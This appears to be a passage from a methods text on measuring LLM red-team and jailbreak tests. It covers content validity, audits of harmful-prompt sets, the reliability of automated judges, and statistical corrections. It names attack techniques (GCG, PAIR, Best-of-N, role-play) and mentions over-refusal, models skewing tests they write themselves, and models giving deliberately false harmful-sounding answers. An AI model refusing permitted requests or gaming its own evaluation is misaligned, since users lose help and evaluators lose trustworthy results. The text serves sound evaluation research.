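The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple index of expert agreement in 1975. Each member of a panel rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of the *N* experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no panelist finds the item essential, to +1, when all of them do, and is zero when exactly half do. For a red-team test, it is more useful to ask the panel whether a chatbot that complied with the prompt would break the rule. The same formula works for those answers.

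Suppose ten experts judge whether each of three draft items for the publisher asks for something forbidden. All ten say that "Who is the murderer in this novel?" does, so its ratio is 1. Only one says that "How do crime writers hide the murderer?" does, so its ratio is (1 − 5)/5 = −0.8. Eight say that "Is the butler innocent?" does, because clearing one suspect gives away part of the ending. Its ratio is 0.6.

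Whether 0.6 is high enough depends on the size of the panel. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes an item needs to make chance an unlikely explanation, treating chance as each expert tossing a coin. Ten experts voting this way would give an item eight or more votes 5.5% of the time and nine or more 1.1% of the time. At the usual 5% limit, an item needs nine votes out of ten, so the butler question, with eight, narrowly fails. A panel of five, six or seven has to be unanimous, while a panel of 20 needs only 15 votes.

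Other indices are more lenient. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a study of a questionnaire for medical students, used both Lawshe's ratio and the item-level content validity index, which is the share of experts who rate an item's relevance 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Items were accepted at 0.78 or above, so eight experts out of ten are enough for an item to pass. Whether a borderline item passes can therefore depend on which index is used.

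Agreement among experts can mislead if they all have the same blind spot. The ratio also doesn't show whether items are missing, as the teaching site Statistics By Jim points out. If the tester forgot to include prompts in another language, every item she did write could still have a ratio of 1. She would notice the omission only by comparing the items with the grid.

### An audit of 160 "harmful" prompts

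Chouldechova and colleagues audited some of the 160 published prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attacks. Chu and colleagues had written ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, taken from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. A prompt belongs in such a set only if complying with it would violate a policy.

The prompts succeeded 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant when they were sent once, without any attack. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%. These results were suspicious because they meant that either the models freely answered forbidden requests or many of the requests were not forbidden.

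The prompts support the second explanation. One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not violate any reasonable interpretation of the policies.

They then compared all ten prompts in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, that seven prompts were borderline, and that the other two were harmless.

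Much of the trouble came from the wording. Eight of the ten prompts begin with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model may answer them as questions about its abilities. One asks whether the model can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for more details. The prompt doesn't mention politics, and the model took "campaign" to mean a marketing campaign. A judge that counts this reply as a successful attack records a violation even though the model wrote no campaign material.

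Suppose a model refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine prompts. Its attack success rate over all ten is 90%. Dropping the harmless prompts and counting the borderline ones as forbidden gives seven out of eight, or 88%. Counting only the clear violation gives zero out of one. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. The audit shows that these ten prompts could not establish that the models broke the ban, though it does not show that they obeyed it.

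In this small audit, Chouldechova and colleagues examined one of the 16 categories in detail and rated the prompts themselves rather than asking an independent panel. The policy also prohibited facilitating campaigning, and several borderline verdicts depend on whether general advice "facilitates" it. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, but probably not about the dating apps.

Harmless prompts also make a test reward over-refusal, because a model that refuses to give dating tips gets a better safety score than one that gives them.

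### What the large reviews found

Two reviews suggest that weak definitions and careless sampling are common. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and identified 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A group of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark worked. They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

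The reviewers also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks consisted entirely of items from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such datasets. Only 17.1% included any items sampled at random from a defined domain.

Items chosen for convenience can differ systematically from the rest of the domain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers. Attack prompts collected from an online forum probably have a similar bias, since people tend to post the attacks that worked.

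Only 8.1% of these benchmarks were about alignment, so the figures mostly describe tests of abilities such as reasoning. The figures are also approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks, of which they reviewed 210. They counted:

- 170 that tested only for known risks with predefined triggers
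- 186 that used a fixed set of data
- 143 that relied on single messages rather than conversations
- 166 that scored mainly or entirely by pass or fail
- 79 that based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

They describe the counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

Not all of these features are faults. A benchmark presented only as a test of single-message attacks can have excellent content validity without including any conversations. The 143 benchmarks have a problem only where their names or conclusions imply broader coverage, as the word "safety" usually does. The last count is more worrying because it suggests that auditors would usually have no outside standard to check the items against.

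### Searching for gaps

Reading every item is slow, and a benchmark's description may not show what it leaves out. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding benchmark items that test a particular use. The user describes the use in ordinary words, such as "writing a function in Python", and a language model turns the description into several invented test questions. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks for those closest in meaning to these questions, and another model removes the obviously irrelevant ones.

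The user looks for gaps by changing one detail of the description and searching again. When Diddee and colleagues asked for items about writing functions in Python, a judge model rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant. The figure was 29% for Java and 10% for Go, which are also widely used. A high score for "programming" on these benchmarks might therefore mostly reflect skill in Python.

These percentages describe the search results, so they don't mean that 87% of all programming items are in Python. A low figure means that the tool found too few relevant items, which could be because few exist or because the search worked badly. Diddee and colleagues checked this with a simpler word-matching search and found the same pattern.

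They also collected 4,260 relevance ratings of retrieved items from ten practitioners. On average, the practitioners found most of the items at least partly relevant, but they often disagreed about how relevant. For one group of searches, the judge model's relevance ratings were much higher than theirs. The tool is therefore better for finding large gaps, like the one between Python and Go, than for measuring small ones.

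Diddee and colleagues tested general benchmarks rather than red-team sets, but their method would also suit the publisher's grid. A tester could search existing attack collections for role-play prompts in English, then in Japanese, and count how many there are in each language.

### How people write the items

Many of the gaps start with the choice of where to get prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who worked with red-team datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Nineteen studied only single messages. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about how large developers write their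 tests.

People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm as well, but one interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a quarter of the set, because their labels did not match his own understanding of copyright. His version therefore tested a noticeably different domain. Another interviewee, who worked abroad, was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home.

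Interviewees also found many near-copies. One said that BeaverTails, a popular set of harmful questions, lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same ones. If a set of 100 prompts contains 20 distinct requests in five wordings each, and a model always treats the five wordings alike, the set has only 20 independent items. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is then about 11 percentage points, rather than the 5 expected from 100 independent items.

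Collecting more prompts doesn't necessarily improve coverage, because many testers may exploit the same weakness. To prevent this, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave each human tester detailed instructions, which a program generated by combining up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester chose and, for some rules, the demographic group to target.

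In January 2024, 227 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model under these instructions. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for groups such as Hispanic men, for which the researchers could not recruit enough testers.

Covering a grid evenly is less useful if the grid leaves out kinds of conversation in which models behave badly. Weidinger and colleagues sorted their red-team conversations into themes, along with two earlier red-team collections and a sample of real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only about 1% of the team's own conversations and less than 1% of each earlier collection. Another 13% of the flagged conversations were about software or images, a theme absent from the team's own.

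The red-team collections may still be well designed, because users flag conversations for many reasons, including ordinary mistakes, and a test of hate speech doesn't need questions about software. The mismatch matters if someone uses a red-team score to predict how often users will have a bad experience.

The choice of testers affects difficulty as well as coverage. A specification makes it possible to combine the two groups that the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter contrasted, many shallow testers and a few experts. The publisher's grid has 80 easy or medium items and 40 hard ones. If a volunteer can write four of the easier items an hour and an expert needs an hour for each hard one, the whole set takes 20 volunteer hours and 40 expert hours. The publisher would still need experts in all three techniques, because someone skilled at role-play attacks may speak only one language.

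Relevant experience does not always make a tester more effective. Weidinger and colleagues had members of each demographic group carry out half the attacks on that group and outsiders carry out the other half, and found no significant difference in how often the attacks succeeded.

### Items written by models

Language models can write test items to fill a grid much faster than people can. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of the benchmarks included items generated by language models, and 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who used a model to cover more topics but also kept human-written prompts, because he found them more subtle and sophisticated.

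Generated items may be too similar in difficulty. If they are all easy, almost every model will resist them, and the scores won't distinguish good models from excellent ones. Testing the items on several models of different strength would reveal this.

A model given the same instruction a thousand times may also produce only variations on a few templates, and any flaw in a template then affects every item built on it. The "Can you" prompts in the political category, whoever wrote them, show how much damage one phrase can do.

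The risk is greatest when a model writes the test for itself or for a closely related model. Suppose there are 100 kinds of forbidden request, and a chatbot recognises and refuses 80 of them. If the publisher asks this chatbot to write forbidden requests, it will write only those 80 kinds. It will refuse them all, for a failure rate of 0%, although a test that covered all 100 kinds equally would give 20%. Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, but the bias would usually favour the model that wrote the items. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own output, so using the same model as the judge could add to the error.

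So far, the case for these risks rests mostly on reasoning, and their size in red-team tests is unknown. The precautions are fairly easy. A tester can use models from several developers to write the items, remove near-copies and ask a panel to rate a random sample. New items also have the advantage of not having leaked into training data yet. But the model that writes them may reproduce questions it saw in training, so Bean and colleagues recommend checking generated items for this too.

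### Can a test cover an open-ended domain?

All of these methods assume that there is a domain to cover. Someone writing an exam on the capitals of Europe can work from a complete list, but nobody has such a list of attacks. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described the space to search as every possible combination of text. Another said that a set of attacks can never be called representative, "because it's kind of a moving target".

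Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas the answers to a test on capital cities stay the same however well people learn them. Yu and colleagues note that a system that resists the attacks its developers anticipated often remains vulnerable to others. On this view, a full grid of test items shows only that the tester has covered everything she thought of.

A test can cover a stated threat model even if it can't cover all attacks. If the publisher states one, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, it can claim, for example, that its items represent three kinds of forbidden result under three techniques, in conversations of up to ten messages. An auditor can check that claim, and new techniques won't make it false.

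A publisher could define its threat model so narrowly that its chatbot is bound to do well, and the test may then no longer be useful. Content validity does not prevent this, because the items may represent the narrow domain perfectly. Someone has to judge whether the threat model resembles the attackers the chatbot will face, which Kane called extrapolation. Publishing the specification before the test at least stops the publisher from dropping columns after seeing the results.

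A threat model can also include attackers who adapt. The publisher could replace the list of prompts with a type of attacker and a time limit, such as a hired tester who has two hours and may change approach after every refusal. It would then sample testers and forbidden requests, and the result would apply to attackers with similar skill and time. However, each chatbot would face different prompts, so a comparison between two chatbots would depend on the two groups of testers being equally skilled.

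Neither approach covers undiscovered techniques. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as bridge engineers do. This makes sense for a determined attacker, who can use every technique in the test and others besides, but less so for ordinary users, most of whom don't attack the chatbot at all and may encounter a much lower failure rate than the benchmark's. Experts would have to judge how large the margin should be, since nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet.

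When testers discover a new technique, the publisher can add a column to the grid. The new overall rate will then cover a different domain from the old one, so a rise from 13.5% to 18% would not necessarily mean the chatbot had become weaker. To find out, the publisher would have to compare results for the original nine cells.

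## Judges checked against human labels

Even a test whose items match its specification will give the wrong attack success rate if the judge misclassifies the replies. Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

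### How judge errors change the measured rate

Let α be the true attack success rate. Real successes make up a share α of the replies, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the other 1 − α, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. On average, therefore:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The publisher's judge flagged all three real leaks, so its true positive rate was 1. It also flagged nine of the other 47 replies, so its false positive rate was 9/47, or about 19%. With a true leak rate of 6%, the formula gives 1 × 0.06 + 0.19 × 0.94, or about 24%, which matches the rate the tester reported.

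False positives matter most when the target model is robust, because almost every reply is then a failed attack that the judge could wrongly flag as a success. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the flagged replies will be mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured rate is too high on average when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above. For this judge, with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 90%, that threshold is one third.

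In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On model A the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On model B it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Model B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its replies harmful. A tester who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on each model could not detect this.

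### An audit that found judges close to guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March, reports that safety judges did only slightly better than chance on replies to adversarial attacks. The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and put them to four open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. They used five attacks:

- plain requests, sent repeatedly
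- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to improve the attack
- Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered prompts
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

Most attacks fail, so to avoid labelling obvious refusals, the researchers had people read only the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured compliance, so a reply whose instructions would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95%.

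Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) were harmful according to these labels. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies. Half of the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The hardest attack to judge varied with the model that had written the reply.

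A judge with a badly chosen cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" might still rank replies well. To test this, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 on GCG, so moving the cut-off would have helped little. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them disagreed with the human labels.

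A judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

The researchers recommend correcting for precision in this way and collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. They also released two datasets. JudgeStressTest has 971 replies that most judges got wrong, for testing new judges. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, raising their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. This selection reduces content validity because it drops 59 requests for a reason unrelated to how dangerous they are.

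The coin-flip result applies only to replies that a first judge had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge gets right and 100 are flagged replies like those in the audit, with 22 real successes. A second judge that flips a coin for each flagged reply will still be right about 950 times in 1,000, but it will report a success rate of about 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. The audit is therefore compatible with judges being very accurate overall, but high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. The audit also can't show how many successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the replies that StrongREJECT labeled safe.

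### Better results from other label studies

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

The HarmBench classifier did about as well as guessing in the March audit but was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set. Since the classifier was the same, the replies and the labelling rules must account for the difference. Mu's first set included refusals, which are easy to judge. The second set excluded refusals and had the same share of real successes as the March audit, 22%, but it was not limited to replies that a judge had flagged. All its replies came from one fairly capable model, GPT-4o mini.

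Accuracy can mislead on the second set, because a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate there, yet only 65% of the successes it reported were real. Mu also acknowledges that each set came from a team that had built one of the six judges, and the labels may reflect that team's idea of success. JADES did best on both its own team's set and the other team's, so favouritism is a less likely explanation for its lead.

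Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the automated scoring of recent commercial models in their *AI Security Leaderboard* against 600 human labels. The scoring agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of replies and had a false positive rate of 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11.4% for cyber attacks.

Those misses matter because the leaderboard calls an attack "universal" only if its measured success rate in some domain exceeds 75%. The scoring has a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%, so an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to measure 75% on average. The scoring may miss fewer successes from the strongest attacks if their replies are clearer, but the leaderboard probably undercounts universal attacks, and Timm and colleagues say there may be more than they found. The labels are weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4.7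 and GPT-5.5 because attacks on these models rarely succeeded, so a random sample of 100 replies from each contained few successes to check.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a judge that labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. The judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Readers therefore can't assume that published success rates are generally too high or too low.

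### Why errors differ by model and attack

Some attacks add meaningless strings of characters to a prompt, and the model may answer with garbled text. Huang and colleagues found that their judge counted replies as successes even when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. They filtered these replies out. Attacks written in ordinary language are less likely to produce such replies, so the same judge can have a higher false positive rate on attacks that use meaningless strings.

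A model may also appear to comply without giving any useful content, as the publisher's chatbot did when it invented murderers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work showing that several common judges count such hallucinations as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites evidence that some models give deliberately false answers that sound harmful, and that these fool judges too.

Reply length seems to matter as well. HarmBench found that measured success rates fell as target models wrote longer replies. Adding text to the end of a harmful reply should not normally make it harmless, unless the model takes back what it said, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates change with length.

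Style can mislead a judge in other ways. In one experiment cited in the March audit, starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge may also favour replies from its own model family. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

When a judge's errors depend on the target model, changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several messages, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on two of the target models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter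 compares this problem to differential item functioning, in which a test item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

Error rates also vary between prompts put to the same model. Biroli checked the replies that one judge had flagged on his 20 hardest prompts and found that almost all were false positives, at a rate of about 1.4% of replies. At that rate, a prompt tried 100 times has a 76% chance of at least one false success, so a prompt that has never worked can look as if it occasionally does.

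A judge can make large errors without overturning a study's conclusions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an image-based attack, and a person labeled 250 of the replies. Chance-corrected agreement between the person and the judge ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the versions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by at most about 7 percentage points and reversed none of the study's main orderings.

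### When human raters disagree

All of these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. A judge can't be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with each other. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator relabelled 124 replies after an interval and gave 93% of them the same label as before. Two of Timm and colleagues' annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80.

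A judge's estimated error rate can depend on who checks its labels. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people reviewed 76 replies that a judge had labelled unsafe. One overruled the judge on 7% of them, another on 9% and the third on 20%. The judge's estimated precision was therefore 93%, 91% or 80%, depending on the reviewer.

Raters disagree more when people dispute what counts as harm. *DisaBench* (2026) tests models for harm to disabled people, such as advice that denies their rights or assumes they are incapable. Chance-corrected agreement between raters averaged only 0.31, and they disagreed on 143 of 525 replies. The harm rate was 17.5% among the replies they agreed on, and 23.6% overall after another rater decided the disputed ones. The overall rate could have ranged from 13%, if that rater had called every disputed reply safe, to 40%, if the rater had called them all harmful.

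*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement. The first is a mistake, such as labelling the prompt instead of the reply, and better training or a second reading can fix it. The second is an unclear rule, such as one that leaves open whether an invented ending counts as a leak, and rewriting the rule can fix it. The third is a difference in values, for example over whether frank information about sex is harmful. Collecting more labels will measure that difference more precisely but won't remove it.

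Raters' values often differ systematically. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people, whose education and past experience of toxic content helped explain their disagreements. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and warn that a majority vote can override the judgement of the people most exposed to a harm.

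The standard for a correct label therefore depends on the claim. For a claim that a model breaks a company's policy, the best standard is a careful reading of the policy by people who know it well. For a claim that a model's replies are offensive, the threat model has to specify whose judgement counts, and different groups may have different values of α. Reporting a rate for each group is more informative than averaging them, but it requires enough raters in each group.

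Agreement with human labels also can't show that the labelling rule was good. The March audit counted faulty instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, but their annotators weren't specialists in the subjects and did not check whether the guidance was accurate. Even if a judge matched either set of labels perfectly, only experts or practical tests could establish whether the replies would help a criminal.

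### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for model B, so the apparent difference between the models disappears.

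The correction can make a comparison worse if the tester uses the same error rates for both models. If she pools her labels and uses the average rates, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, the false gap between the models grows from 14 points to more than 20, because dividing by TPR − FPR enlarges any difference between their measured success rates. Multiplying by precision, as the March audit did, removes the false positives but does not add back the successes the judge missed.

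| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Multiplying by precision | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Formula with pooled error rates | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Formula with each model's own error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrated this failure with biology exam questions whose answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a TPR − FPR of only 0.09.

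Fiedler advises testers to report TPR − FPR for each model and to distrust a shared correction if the values differ. But a shared correction can fail even when the values are equal, as it does in the example of models A and B, where TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates. The judge scores a large number of replies, N, and people label a further random sample of n replies that the judge also scores. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is:

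α = (judge's average over the N replies) + (average of human label − judge's verdict over the n replies)

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of model B's replies and counts 60% as successes. People then label another 200 replies and count 100 successes, while the judge counts 120 in the same sample. The judge's rate is 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

The variance of the estimate has one part for each sample:

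variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of human label − judge's verdict) / n

Having the judge score more replies costs little and shrinks the first part of the variance. The second part depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, so a better judge gives a more precise result from the same number of labels. For model B, the variance is 0.24/1,000 + 0.19/200, or about 0.0012, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.8 percentage points either side of the estimate.

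Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also describe a tuned version, which starts from the human average and gives the judge's verdicts less weight if they are unreliable. Their equations give these intervals for model B, with 1,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones:

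| Method | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±10.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.7 |

A judge that is 80% accurate therefore adds little to 200 human labels, and a tester using the Rogan–Gladen formula would do better to ignore the judge. If the judge were right 95% of the time, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, prediction-powered inference would narrow the interval to about ±4.4 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to give a more precise answer than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough.

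The formula works better than prediction-powered inference when the labelled replies come from a different source. Suppose the tester labels an older set of model B's replies, in which only 20% of attacks succeeded, and the judge's TPR and FPR are unchanged. The judge would report 42% on that set, which is 22 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 22 points from the new rate of 60% and get 38%. The formula would still give the true rate of 50%, because it takes only the TPR and FPR from the labelled set. Both methods fail if a new attack produces a new kind of reply and the judge's error rates change.

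Many existing label sets can't be used directly with either method because the researchers deliberately chose difficult or flagged replies. A tester can correct for this by reweighting the sample if she knows how the replies were chosen and every kind of reply had some chance of selection. Reweighting can't correct the March audit's labels because replies that StrongREJECT passed as safe could not have been selected.

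Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack. Readers can then see whether a comparison is fair, even if it isn't corrected for the judge's errors, but separate reporting takes many labels. Estimating a TPR near 80% and an FPR near 20%, each to within 10 points, takes about 60 real successes and 60 real failures. Four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, which need about 2,400 labels. An any-of-K rate would need further labels for the outcome of all K tries together.

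The most robust models are the hardest to check. If only 1% of attacks succeed, finding 60 real successes means labelling about 6,000 replies. Reading every reply that the judge flags takes less work, since the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag about 59 in 1,000. That removes the false positives and leaves only the missed successes unknown. If people then read 300 of the unflagged replies at random and find no successes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged replies are successes. For a model this robust, the true success rate could still be about twice the rate confirmed from the flagged replies.

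## Statistical models of responses: does one score measure one thing?

Even after a tester corrects for her judge's errors, an attack success rate is an average over items. Two chatbots with the same average may have failed completely different items, so calling them "equally resistant" could mislead. That description is justified only if the items all measure the same attribute. Statisticians can test this by examining which models passed which items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every item, which would let others run such tests.

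### A table of models and items

Suppose the publisher's tester runs her items on ten chatbots and records the results in a table with a row for each chatbot and a column for each item. She enters 1 (a pass) if the chatbot resisted the attack and 0 if the attack succeeded. A chatbot's pass rate is then 100% minus its attack success rate.

An evaluator fitting a statistical model to responses has to decide what each row of the data represents. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook treats a single language model as the test-taker on a knowledge test. For an agent, the test-taker is the model together with its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and lets it retry. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analyzed 35 runs of coding agents that combined models and scaffolds in several ways, and estimated that the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular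 pairing for 5%. The same problem arises in red-teaming when a chatbot has a separate filter on its replies, since a high score may be due mostly to the filter.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that to measure an item's difficulty, we need to know which chatbots failed it as well as what share did. Suppose that, out of ten chatbots, the five weakest fail one item and the five strongest fail another. Both items have a 50% failure rate, but only the first behaves as a test item should, with weaker chatbots more likely to fail it than stronger ones.

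### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the properties of the chatbots and the items together. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a chatbot passes an item as:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the chatbot's ability, which in a red-team test means its resistance to attack. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a chatbot passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply it separates more resistant chatbots from less resistant ones. Analysts usually set the scale so that abilities have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

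Consider two role-play items with the same difficulty, b = 1, but different discriminations:

| Chatbot's ability | Chance of passing if a = 2 | Chance of passing if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 27% |
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |

At the midpoint, the curve's slope is a/4. A chatbot that improves by a tenth of a unit there gains about 5 percentage points on the item with a = 2, but just over 1 point on the other.

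The Rasch model, one variant of the formula, gives every item the same discrimination. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a three-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses, and a four-parameter version, which adds a ceiling for careless mistakes by able test-takers. In a red-team test, a lenient judge can create a floor by passing some harmful replies, however weak the chatbot is.

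All these versions make three assumptions, which *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists as unidimensionality, local independence and monotonicity. Unidimensionality means that all the items measure a single ability. Local independence means that, once we know a chatbot's ability, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. Near-copies of an item violate this assumption, because a chatbot that fails on one wording will probably fail on another. Monotonicity means that a chatbot with more ability is never less likely to pass an item.

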